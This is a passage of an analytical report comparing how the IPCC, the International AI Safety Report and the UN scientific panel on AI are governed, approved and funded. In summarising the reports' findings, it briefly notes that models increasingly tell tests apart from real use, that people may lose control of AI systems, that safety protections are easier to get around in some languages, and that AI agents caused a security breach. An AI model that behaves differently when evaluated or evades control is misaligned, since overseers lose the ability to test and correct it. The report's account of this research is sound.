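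### What the agreement of governments is worth

In return for these losses, the IPCC gets what Pachauri called "ownership" by governments, which makes it awkward for them to disown the text. Field and Vicente Barros, who had co-chaired Working Group II, considered this ownership a key part of the reports' influence.

The clearest benefit of line-by-line approval is in negotiations. Under the Paris Agreement, governments hold a "global stocktake" of their collective progress on climate change every five years. When they concluded the first one in Dubai in 2023, they included in the outcome the IPCC's figures for the emission cuts needed to limit warming to 1.5°C, which are 43 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035, relative to 2019. In Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the IPCC's timetable, Bill Hare, who runs the research group Climate Analytics, said that IPCC co-chairs or authors took part in the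 workshops beforehand and pushed back on countries' arguments. Approval presumably makes this easier, because a delegate's own government has already accepted the sentence in question.

But governments and courts have also relied on IPCC text that nobody approved line by line. At the 2007 climate conference in Bali, negotiators cited pages from the Technical Summary and a chapter of the Fourth Assessment in a footnote to their main decision. The chapter page had a table with a range of emissions cuts for industrialised countries, 25 to 40 per cent by 2020. Governments had accepted that chapter but had not approved it line by line. In 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court relied on the same range when it upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its emissions by at least 25 per cent. Line-by-line approval therefore adds less authority than its defenders sometimes suggest, at least when a chapter contains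 a number that governments or courts need.

Governments can also cite what an approved summary leaves out. During negotiations over the mitigation summary of the Sixth Assessment, fossil-fuel-producing countries removed references to the need to phase out fossil fuels. The following year the United Arab Emirates, which presided over the Dubai conference, said there was "no science" behind the demand for a phase-out. A spokesperson later defended the statement as quoting the science.

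### The timetable of the Seventh Assessment

Governments also need consensus on the IPCC's work plan and budget. Since January 2024 they have failed to agree on when to publish the three main volumes of the Seventh Assessment, and the cycle is now nearly three and a half years old. In the six earlier cycles, they took between seven months and just under two years to settle the timetable, by Carbon Brief's count.

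The dispute is mostly about whether all three volumes should come out before the second global stocktake ends at the COP33 climate conference in November 2028. When governments first tried to agree on a timetable, in Istanbul, most supported an accelerated one, but a few blocked it. A participant quoted in *IPCC*, Carbon Brief's account of that meeting, said most of the resistance came from Saudi Arabia, China and India. Russia and Kenya have since argued for a slower schedule too. Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want the volumes by 2028, according to Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*.

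Governments that want more time say that officials and experts in poorer countries cannot review several long drafts at once. They also want a later cut-off for new literature, because researchers in developing countries face more obstacles to getting published. Patricia Nying'uro, Kenya's representative to the IPCC, has said that the faster schedule doesn't give those researchers enough time to do and publish their studies. Saudi Arabia adds that the IPCC's mandate is broader than providing inputs to the stocktake.

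The IPCC's co-chairs replied that the reviews overlap on purpose, so that experts can see two drafts side by side. Luxembourg said the Sixth Assessment was a poor comparison because the pandemic had delayed it, and that the schedule was not rushed compared with the Fifth. Carbon Brief's dates don't fully support either side. The mitigation volume came out about five years into the Fourth Assessment cycle and six years into the Fifth, and under the faster options it would come out a little over five years into the Seventh.

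De Pryck told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", because some countries benefit if the reports are late, but that some of the comments about inclusivity are legitimate. This seems fair. But the least developed countries mostly want the faster schedule, even though a rushed review should hurt them most. This makes it harder to believe that concerns about inclusivity fully explain the opposition to that schedule.

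In October 2026, governments met in Addis Ababa and failed for the sixth time. They did reduce seven proposals to four, as Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, reported:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
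| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, suspended the session and called it a "profound disappointment". Governments had also failed to agree on a budget for the rest of the cycle, which left the IPCC with a "serious funding crisis", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting. The United States had missed an IPCC session for the first time in February 2025, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* reported. Its later withdrawal had already put the budget under significant pressure, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026).

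The session resumed online in December, and early on the 4th governments agreed on a budget for 2027 and put off a decision on the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC announced that it could continue work on all its planned reports. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, told Le Figaro this was "misleading", because the work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

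Authors are still drafting, and nobody has changed their science. But Skea warned in April that publication by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. Governments have missed that deadline, so the two faster options look doubtful, though nobody has formally dropped them.

If the later volumes miss the stocktake, governments may have to plan their next steps without an agreed view on critical issues, such as how far some warming can be reversed (Varadhan 2026, *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*). De Pryck expects them to use other sources, including the UN Environment Programme's annual reports and updates from the International Energy Agency, as they did in the first stocktake. Hare is more worried, and thinks the absence of the IPCC's reports would open the space for "other sources of so-called science".

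## How does the International AI Safety Report work without government approval?

The AI Safety Report doesn't need governments to agree on its timetable, outline or wording, so it can't get stuck the way the IPCC's Seventh Assessment has. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, and the chair, Yoshua Bengio, makes the final decisions on the text.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

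At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 30 nations agreed to develop an independent international report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*. As the host, the UK commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner and professor at the Université de Montréal, and supplied a secretariat in its new AI Safety Institute. In February 2024, the UK government announced the report's guiding principles, which it said were inspired by best practice at bodies such as the IPCC.

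The first version, an interim report, took about six months. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, advertised for people to draft sections of one to ten pages and told them to expect a week or two of full-time work in March 2024. The report came out that May, in time for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition followed in January 2025, about a month later than planned, and Bengio's team presented it at the Paris summit in February.

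The team then began to issue Key Updates, short reports between full editions, because the field was moving too fast for one report a year, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The October 2025 update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*) covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. A November update by Bengio and colleagues covered technical safeguards and risk management.

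The second full edition appeared in February 2026, shortly before a summit in New Delhi and a year after planning for it began. The IPCC took about four times as long to produce its 2021 volume on the physical science, though that was a much larger job.

In New Delhi, Bengio said he was committed to supporting further reports of this kind, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Each edition so far has come out shortly before an AI summit. The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), so the first half of 2027 is a reasonable guess for a third edition. Bengio may be busy by then, because he also co-chairs the UN AI panel, and Mila says its next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in May 2027.

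### Who writes it and who reviews it

The 2026 edition had 33 writers besides Bengio: two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24, most of them at universities, think tanks and non-profit research groups (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The 2024 advertisement offered to pay writers and excluded anyone employed by a commercial company. IPCC authors, by contrast, are unpaid and may come from industry.

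The AI Safety Report's writers are also less geographically diverse than the IPCC's. Apart from Kwan Yee Ng of Beijing-based Concordia AI, almost all the 2026 writers gave North American or European affiliations. About half of the IPCC's current authors come from developing countries and economies in transition.

Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, nominated by governments and international bodies, and to 24 senior advisers, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Companies and civil society organisations also review it. The writers consider all the comments and decide which to act on.

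This outside review has become much broader. In the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the secretariat thanked five organisations for their comments. All five were based in the UK, and one was the AI Safety Institute, which also hosted the secretariat. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 14 companies and 19 civil society organisations as reviewers. The 2026 edition had 18 companies and 30 civil society organisations.

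The frontier developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both full editions of the report, and OpenAI reviewed the second. The Chinese developer Zhipu is listed as a reviewer only for the first. These companies know their own models best and can catch mistakes that others would miss, but they are commenting on a text about the dangers of their own products. The IPCC publishes review comments and the writers' replies. The AI Safety Report's rules don't require this, so readers have to trust that no company persuaded the writers to remove a statement it disliked.

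A smaller problem is that five of the civil society organisations that reviewed the 2026 edition, including SaferAI and the Alan Turing Institute, also had staff on the writing team. This is hard to avoid in a small field, but in 2010 the InterAcademy Council wanted the IPCC to check for this kind of overlap.

The secretariat recruits writers, convenes the panel, compiles its comments and coordinates the resulting edits. For the 2026 edition it had nine people from the UK institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, and five from Mila. The institute's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, supported the work on the first edition, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), and the Crown owns the copyright. The UK has promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international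 home. The secretariat was still in the UK institute when the 2026 edition came out.

### What governments may do to the text

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of principles and procedures, sets out the rules. Each country invited to Bletchley may nominate one member of the panel, which should meet at least twice during work on a report. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the members to a consensus on the content. If the members can't agree, the chair decides. Members then receive a near-final version, and any who still disagree may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

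| Step | IPCC | AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Governments agree on an outline | The chair decides |
| Writers | Governments and observers nominate, the Bureau selects | The chair appoints |
| Drafts | Governments comment, and authors must reply in writing | Panel members comment, and writers use what they find appropriate |
| Final wording | Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters | The chair decides |
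| Unresolved objection | Governments may delete the sentence or record the disagreement | The panel member may have a dissenting view noted |

These rules do not allow a government to insert a sentence, remove one or delay publication. A government that objects can at most obtain a note, and strictly speaking it is the government's nominee who has the right to request it. The UK wrote the rules for the interim report and the first edition, and said they should be reviewed before any more reports. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same arrangement for 2026, in which the panel gave "technical feedback only".

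Because the report doesn't need government approval, a government can leave without stopping it. A lawyer from the US Department of Commerce was on the panel in July 2025. The 2026 edition came out without the United States on its list of nominating countries.

Some panel members are much closer to their governments than others. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, lists university or academy professors for Brazil, China and India, and serving officials for France, Kenya and Singapore. Japan's nominee was the chief technology officer of Sony.

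The UK government goes too far when it says there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the first edition. Officials and companies commented on drafts, and the writers acted on those comments where they saw a need. It would be more accurate to say that neither governments nor companies controlled the content, which is still a considerable achievement.

### A narrower second edition

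Every edition has covered only general-purpose AI. The first edition covered what this kind of AI can do, what risks it brings and how to reduce them. Benefits get little space. The executive summary of the 2026 edition mentions useful applications in healthcare, science and education, but mostly as a reason to manage the risks. A health minister deciding whether to buy AI tools for hospitals will have to look elsewhere for most of the evidence.

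The second edition narrowed the scope further. The first had covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, among other things. After consultation, Bengio dropped these topics and concentrated on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. He explained in his foreword that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement other work, including that of the UN AI panel.

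The remaining risks fall into three groups. Malicious use covers scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability and the possibility that people lose control of AI systems. Systemic risks are effects on jobs and human autonomy.

It isn't obvious why some of these risks count as emerging. Scams with AI-generated content hardly need the most advanced model, while bias can affect frontier models as well as older ones. The boundary probably depends as much on the division of labour with other bodies as on any difference between the risks.

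The 2026 edition found that capabilities had continued to improve and that evidence for several risks was growing. Leading systems had achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and could reliably do some coding tasks that take a programmer half an hour, but still had trouble counting objects in an image. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. State-linked attackers were using AI in real cyber operations. Testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguished tests from real use. Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management was still voluntary. Progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at the same rate or speed up dramatically. These findings describe the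 evidence at the start of 2026, and AI has advanced a good deal since.

Bengio and colleagues organise the report around what they call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early have to rely on weak evidence and may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for strong evidence may act too late. The report is meant to make this choice easier by setting out what researchers know and don't know, but it doesn't include advice on when to act.

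### The chair's opinions

Bengio decides the report's final wording, so readers will reasonably ask what he believes. He has warned since 2023 that AI could threaten humanity's survival. He also founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI designs, and its name appears beside his in the report. In *Yoshua Bengio*, a February 2026 interview in Transformer, he argued that countries have a rational interest in reaching an international agreement on AI. He made clear that he was speaking as a researcher and not as the chair, but the article also covers the report's findings, and many readers won't remember which opinions he gave in which role.

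In New Delhi he said that everybody is biased, himself included, and that a report therefore needs a group of people who can catch each other's unsupported claims. He also wants scientists who write for policymakers to claim only what they are completely sure of. Writers who follow that rule are more likely to understate a speculative danger than to exaggerate it. Brysse and Oreskes thought climate scientists had also understated dangers.

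The group includes people who disagree with Bengio. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists known for doubting predictions of AI catastrophe, both worked on the 2026 edition, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer. But Bengio appoints the writers and senior advisers who are supposed to correct him, and he settles disputes with the panel. The IPCC divides these powers between an elected Bureau and its member governments.

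Judging roughly from the table of contents, the report doesn't seem to be built around its chair's greatest fear. Loss of control, the danger most closely associated with his warnings, takes up about eight of the 51 pages on risks in the 2026 edition. It is the longest of the eight risk sections, but only by a page. Page counts can't show whether the wording is fair, though.

### One host government

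The UK commissions the report, houses most of the secretariat and owns the copyright. Ali understandably called the first edition a "U.K. government report" in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, though Princeton researchers had helped to write it.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the host institute's legitimacy as strained, because a ministerial decision created it without legislation and its mandate shifted twice in 15 months. The institute moved from AI safety in general towards national security, leaving out bias, discrimination and wider harms to society. The same paper rates the institute's accountability as adequate because it publishes its evaluations and testing software.

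The report dropped its coverage of bias too, a year after the institute took its new name. There is little evidence that the host influenced this decision. Bengio gave other reasons for it, and the 2026 edition kept its sections on jobs and human autonomy, which have little to do with national security.

Influence through the secretariat is harder to rule out. Its staff advise Bengio on whom to appoint and handle the panel's objections and the resulting edits. The host therefore has many informal chances to affect the text, although it has no formal authority over it. The rules call for an open process "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues", and outsiders can't easily tell how often that exception applies. It helps that some of the secretariat's staff work for Mila rather than the British government.

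A single host can also work faster. Thirty governments probably could not have agreed on a budget, a staff and a chair quickly enough to publish anything by the following May. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2024 that the report had accomplished a great deal in a short time.

### What governments have done with it

Governments have less reason to feel bound by a report they have not approved, so the AI Safety Report relies on its panel members to share and promote the findings in their own countries, a role described in the UK's list of members. Australia's industry department posted the 2026 edition on its website and noted that Liming Zhu of the national science agency had represented the country on the panel that advised Bengio and colleagues. The UK government published translations of the first edition's executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish.

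Ministers have also written forewords, where they can stress their own priorities without changing the report's text. In the 2026 edition, the UK's Kanishka Narayan hoped that a shared understanding of AI would build trust and enable adoption. India's Ashwini Vaishnaw asked for fair access to computing power and data for poorer countries.

The summits have given the report an audience of ministers. In New Delhi, Singapore's Josephine Teo discussed the report on stage with Bengio and described a recent law that makes online services remove harmful images after being notified of them. The 2026 edition also covers such images, but she did not say that the report had influenced the law. None of these examples compares with the Dutch Supreme Court's use of an IPCC table, or with the figures that governments copied into the first global stocktake. However, the report is less than three years old,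 and the IPCC's examples come from much later in its history.

Bengio thinks a step is missing between the report and political decisions. In New Delhi he suggested that scientists, including economists and social scientists, set out a range of policy options, including doing nothing, and the likely consequences of each, without recommending one. According to Digital Watch, Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the report and a former White House science official, said on the same panel that the report's sections already end with some mention of policy.

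The IPCC already assesses options in this way, and some of its worst arguments with governments have been over these assessments, including the one in Berlin over the Kyoto Protocol. Under the AI Safety Report's rules, delegates could not have cut any of the passage on the Protocol, but they could still have ignored it.

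## How was the UN scientific panel on AI designed, and what was left unsettled?

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, created the UN AI panel. This gives the panel a broader claim to legitimacy than the AI Safety Report, which is easy to dismiss as a British document. Governments in the Assembly agreed on what the panel should produce but not on how it should work.

### What the resolution provides

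The UN General Assembly founded the panel through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. Governments had promised such a panel in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. They then negotiated for several months in New York, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

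Under the resolution, 40 experts serve in their personal capacity for three years. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and publish one summary report a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which is nearly the IPCC's own wording. The resolution provides for an annual report "including thematic briefs", which could mean that the briefs are part of the report, but the panel takes it to allow separate papers between reports.

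The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue, which meets for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. The panel's co-chairs can also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear delegates' views. The resolution gives delegates at these meetings no power over the report's text.

The UN Secretary-General holds an open call for members and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly appoints. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve. Governments can nominate people, but the Secretary-General need only give those nominations "due consideration".

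The panel may not assess military AI, and negotiators tightened this exclusion between drafts. The June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) stated only that the resolution itself focused on non-military AI. The July draft extended the limit to all work of the panel and the Dialogue, and governments kept that wording.

Excluding military uses leaves a large gap in any assessment of risk. The panel has concluded that its mandate does not cover military chemical and biological misuse. It can apparently study whether AI would help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not whether it would help a state's weapons programme. The line must be even harder to draw for cyberattacks, since soldiers and criminals can use the same tools.

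### The argument over a link to governments

Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), he recalls that negotiators disagreed about how independent of governments the panel should be. Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel that would let them give guidance on its administration and governance. They also wanted more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

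This is one side's account, but the positions make sense. A government with few AI researchers and no large AI companies has few other ways to get experts to look at its problems, and developing countries had complained that the early IPCC neglected them. The richer countries could point to what happens in IPCC approval sessions. They also had less to lose by taking their position, because their universities and companies already do much of the research any panel would have to assess.

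In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed one of several intermediate designs, which had an advisory council of 40 member states, a separate committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, and four working groups. The final resolution has no council of states.

Governments found it much easier to agree that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. They also wanted to protect it from UN influence. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for AI mandates and a shrinking pool of donations, and some lobby governments or interpret the rules to suit themselves. Governments therefore wanted the UN to handle administration and logistics but stay out of the panel's working procedures and the content of its reports.

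### The missing rules

The resolution is four pages long and contains no rules of procedure. Oweke explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the panel, so they settled for a vague text. The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity each have a plenary of member states, which decides matters such as how to handle conflicts of interest, prepare reports and make decisions. The UN AI panel has no plenary, and Oweke points out that its co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write the rules from scratch.

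| Subject | What the resolution settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs | What powers the chairs have |
| Conflicts of interest | Candidates disclose all conflicts when nominated, and members continue to do so | Who judges the disclosures, whether anyone publishes them, and when a member must stand aside |
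| Reports | One a year, with thematic briefs if the panel wants them | Who drafts, who reviews, and what happens when members disagree |
| Outside experts | The panel may consult them informally | Whether they see drafts |
| Money | Donors may contribute, and their contributions are public | Whether donors may attach conditions |
| Mistakes | Nothing | Who corrects them, and how |

Gaps like these can seem minor until something goes wrong. The IPCC adopted its protocol for handling errors only after the glacier episode.

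According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the UK's representative urged the panel's members, when they were appointed in February 2026, to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion. He also asked them to publish these procedures.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not appear to have published rules of procedure by early December 2026. Its *FAQ* covers the disclosure of interests and the role of the secretariat, but not these rules. The members have probably agreed on some working methods among themselves, since 40 people could hardly write a report without deciding who drafts what, but outsiders can't check whether the members follow them.

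### The forty members

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applicants from over 140 countries. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applicants. The General Assembly then appointed his 40 candidates, this time after a vote. On 3 March 2026 the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

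The panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each. The panel is much more diverse, at least by nationality, than the team that wrote the AI Safety Report.

The panel is less diverse by workplace than by nationality. According to the biographies on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page, eight members have posts at American universities, though only two are on the panel as Americans. The members from Senegal and Latvia both work at Princeton, and the Iranian member is at Carnegie Mellon. This isn't surprising, since scientists tend to go where the research money is. Other members work in their home countries, including Brazil, Chile, India, South Africa and Uganda.

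Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies, and he questioned whether the panel could be protected from the industry's influence. He didn't name them, but the panel includes employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. It also includes a managing director of Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own AI models. At the appointment meeting, Ukraine raised a potential conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

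The five members who work for companies bring useful knowledge, as company members do at the IPCC, and they can't outvote the other 35, if the panel votes at all. A bigger concern is that they may help write about their own employers' products. The panel's first report cites AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures, as a scientific success. Its account of open-source AI mentions Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Sberbank's GigaChat. Most surveys of the field would mention at least the first three of these systems. But the panel hasn't published its members' declarations of interest or a rule on when members must stand aside, so readers can't tell whether these companies' employees helped write those passages.

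### A report in three months

The panel had to present something at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, only four months after its first meeting. It met in person for three days and held more than 60 virtual meetings (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The in-person meeting was in Madrid in April, according to the panel's home page. Ressa told reporters at the launch on 1 July that the writing had taken about a month and a half and that the figures ran through May, according to a United Nations transcript.

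The panel produced a 58-page "preliminary" report and plans to publish its first comprehensive one in 2027. The panel's description of the process mentions no outside review of drafts, and the panel was to consult external experts more widely afterwards.

The panel's reference list includes the 2026 AI Safety Report twice, under different numbers, which suggests haste. Bengio also chaired that report, and the panel cites it for the idea of the evidence dilemma, which both reports treat as a central problem for governments. Agreement between the two assessments therefore counts as somewhat less than two independent opinions.

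The panel found that AI capabilities were improving quickly. By one estimate, the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months. More than a billion people were using conversational AI each week. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China had 15 per cent. Nobody had a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Developers had optimised their models for only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages. One translation involving Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel could not draw confident conclusions about AI's effects on jobs or economy-wide productivity. It describes these findings as its members' "broad consensus".

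At the launch, several reporters asked what governments should do, and the co-chairs declined to make recommendations. Bengio said that recommendations would politicise the panel's work. In his view, people distort the truth when they mix it with their preferences, and he gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. People who had seen that wrangling had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart, and the UN now has the Global Dialogue for policy.

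The panel didn't keep to this rule perfectly. In its report, it described regular discussions between frontier developers, governments and scientists as "critical", and a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for hosting them. That may well be right, but it is a mild recommendation in favour of the organisation that houses the panel.

### Money and staff

The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources", which in practice meant that it would need donors. The panel's report lists four: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund created by the founder of eBay. According to the secretariat, the panel could not have done its work without them. The resolution refers to voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency", but the report discloses only the donors'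 names, not the amounts they gave.

The staffing didn't turn out as governments had intended either. Oweke writes that they were unwilling to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and wanted to draw on the expertise of all the UN bodies that work on AI. The resolution mentions those bodies but doesn't exclude the office, which now coordinates the secretariat. Its staff also handle fundraising, logistics and communications for the panel, and it helped screen the candidates. Nine rapporteurs came from other UN bodies, such as the ITU, UNESCO and the UN human rights office, and three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting.

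The panel has some protection against influence from its own staff. Those who help with drafting answer to the panel, not the UN office, on the substance of the text. According to the panel's FAQ, the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work, and the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Each member has also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. That promise should work well against an order from a ministry but less well against the ordinary influence of the people who organise the meetings and raise the money. The panel has not explained how it limits that influence.

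### What the critics said

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the public has to take the panel's independence on trust. The panel had named its donors but had not disclosed how much each gave, how much of it was in kind or what conditions applied. It had also published no declarations of its members' interests. The researchers stressed that they had no evidence that companies or governments had captured the panel.

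Other scientific bodies handle conflicts of interest in different ways. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee that reviews confidential forms. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish each member's declaration, as the medicines agency does. They also want a committee that can tell members to stand aside, pooled funding that nobody can tie to a particular report, and a firewall between the scientists and the UN office.

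These requests are reasonable, and most would take little effort to meet. The InterAcademy Council considered confidential forms sufficient for the IPCC, but publishing the forms seems more important for the UN panel, because it has no plenary of governments to check that someone has read them.

The critics are less convincing on the panel's choice of topics. They argue that the report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, covers the everyday harms of existing systems in much less depth, and so mirrors the research interests of some of the most prominent members. But the chapters on particular domains give about five pages to human rights, democracy, culture and children, and three to security and the environment. The executive summary also covers sexual abuse images, deepfakes and chatbot users' mental health before catastrophic risk. The critics are right, though, that the panel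 never explains how it chose or ranked its topics, saying only that it concentrated on some of the most pressing ones.

Tucker and colleagues also find it unclear whether governments filter the panel's reports as they do the IPCC's summaries. It seems fairly clear that they do not, since the panel states that it had full discretion over the content and the resolution includes no provision for governments to approve it. It is harder to say whether the panel is free to set its own agenda.

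Virginia Dignum, one of the critics, discloses that she sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published the critics' article, disclosed beneath the text that it has itself received money from the Omidyar Network.

A second critic, Salvaggio (2026), objected to the panel's definition of AI. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* compares it with earlier official definitions. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some degree of autonomy, but it dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 restored the reference to design. The UN panel describes AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor designers. Salvaggio argues that this obscures the responsibility of the people who build AI, and that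 governments will copy the error into their policies. He connects the definition to Bengio's warnings about systems that act in ways their designers didn't expect.

The panel's definition is probably careless, but it is weak evidence that the panel wants to excuse developers. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the panel wrote elsewhere in the report that harm comes primarily from decisions about design and deployment. The co-chair he criticises had also told reporters at the launch that AI "is developed by humans under societal rules and incentives". Official definitions do get copied, as when the EU borrowed from the OECD's, but the panel introduced this one with "broadly speaking", and no law depends on it.

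The panel doesn't seem to have replied publicly to either article.

### Who sets the agenda?

In July, the panel listed subjects for future thematic briefs, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance measures. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) announced the first brief, which instead concerned a security breach by AI agents that summer. In November, the panel published a brief on capacity-building, meaning the skills, data, computing power and institutions that a country needs to benefit from AI.

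The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* illustrates how broad the panel's work is. It reports the panel's finding that countries don't have to develop frontier models to benefit from AI. Systems designed for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits. But a model that works well in English may perform badly in other languages, and its safety protections are easier to get around in some of them. The panel suggests that countries can check for these problems with tests developed by native speakers. The AI Safety Report, which focuses on emerging risks, gives much less attention to such matters, though they are probably more pressing for most governments than the behaviour of the newest models.

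The subjects the panel listed in July didn't include capacity-building, but governments had been asking about it. At the appointment meeting in February, China urged the panel to treat it as a "core issue". Bengio recalled at the launch that when the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly in June, delegates asked many questions about the divide between countries with advanced AI and those without it.

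The members may simply have thought the subject important, but the panel has also written that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Developing countries failed to get a formal link between governments and the panel in 2025. An informal one now seems to be forming, without rules about who may ask for what.

The General Assembly may decide at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, whether the panel's terms of reference continue. The members serve until early 2029, so their work will come up for renewal while they are still serving, which gives them a reason to keep governments interested.

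## Would government approval make an AI assessment more influential?

Governments have much less power over the two AI assessments than over an IPCC summary. The comparison below is based on the IPCC's procedures, the UK government's 2024 rules for the AI Safety Report, and the General Assembly resolution that created the UN AI panel.

| | IPCC | AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
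| Who belongs | 195 governments | No members, but 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers for 2026 | 40 experts, in their personal capacity |
| Who picks the authors | An elected Bureau, from nominees | The chair | The Secretary-General recommends the experts and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who sets the scope | Governments, by agreeing on an outline | The chair | The experts, within a mandate that excludes military AI |
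| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair | The experts |
| How often it reports | Roughly every six or seven years, with special reports in between | About once a year, plus Key Updates | Once a year, plus thematic briefs |
| Which negotiation it feeds | The UN climate talks | None, though it informs the AI summits | None yet, though it informs the Global Dialogue |

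### The case for involving governments

In the August 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues argued for a government role. They worry that governments that had no part in an assessment may ignore it, however good the science is. If governments help to produce it, they argue, the findings gain political legitimacy, and the officials involved build relationships and some will to act. This is plausible, because an official who has spent a week arguing over a draft knows what is in it and has to explain the result to a minister at home.

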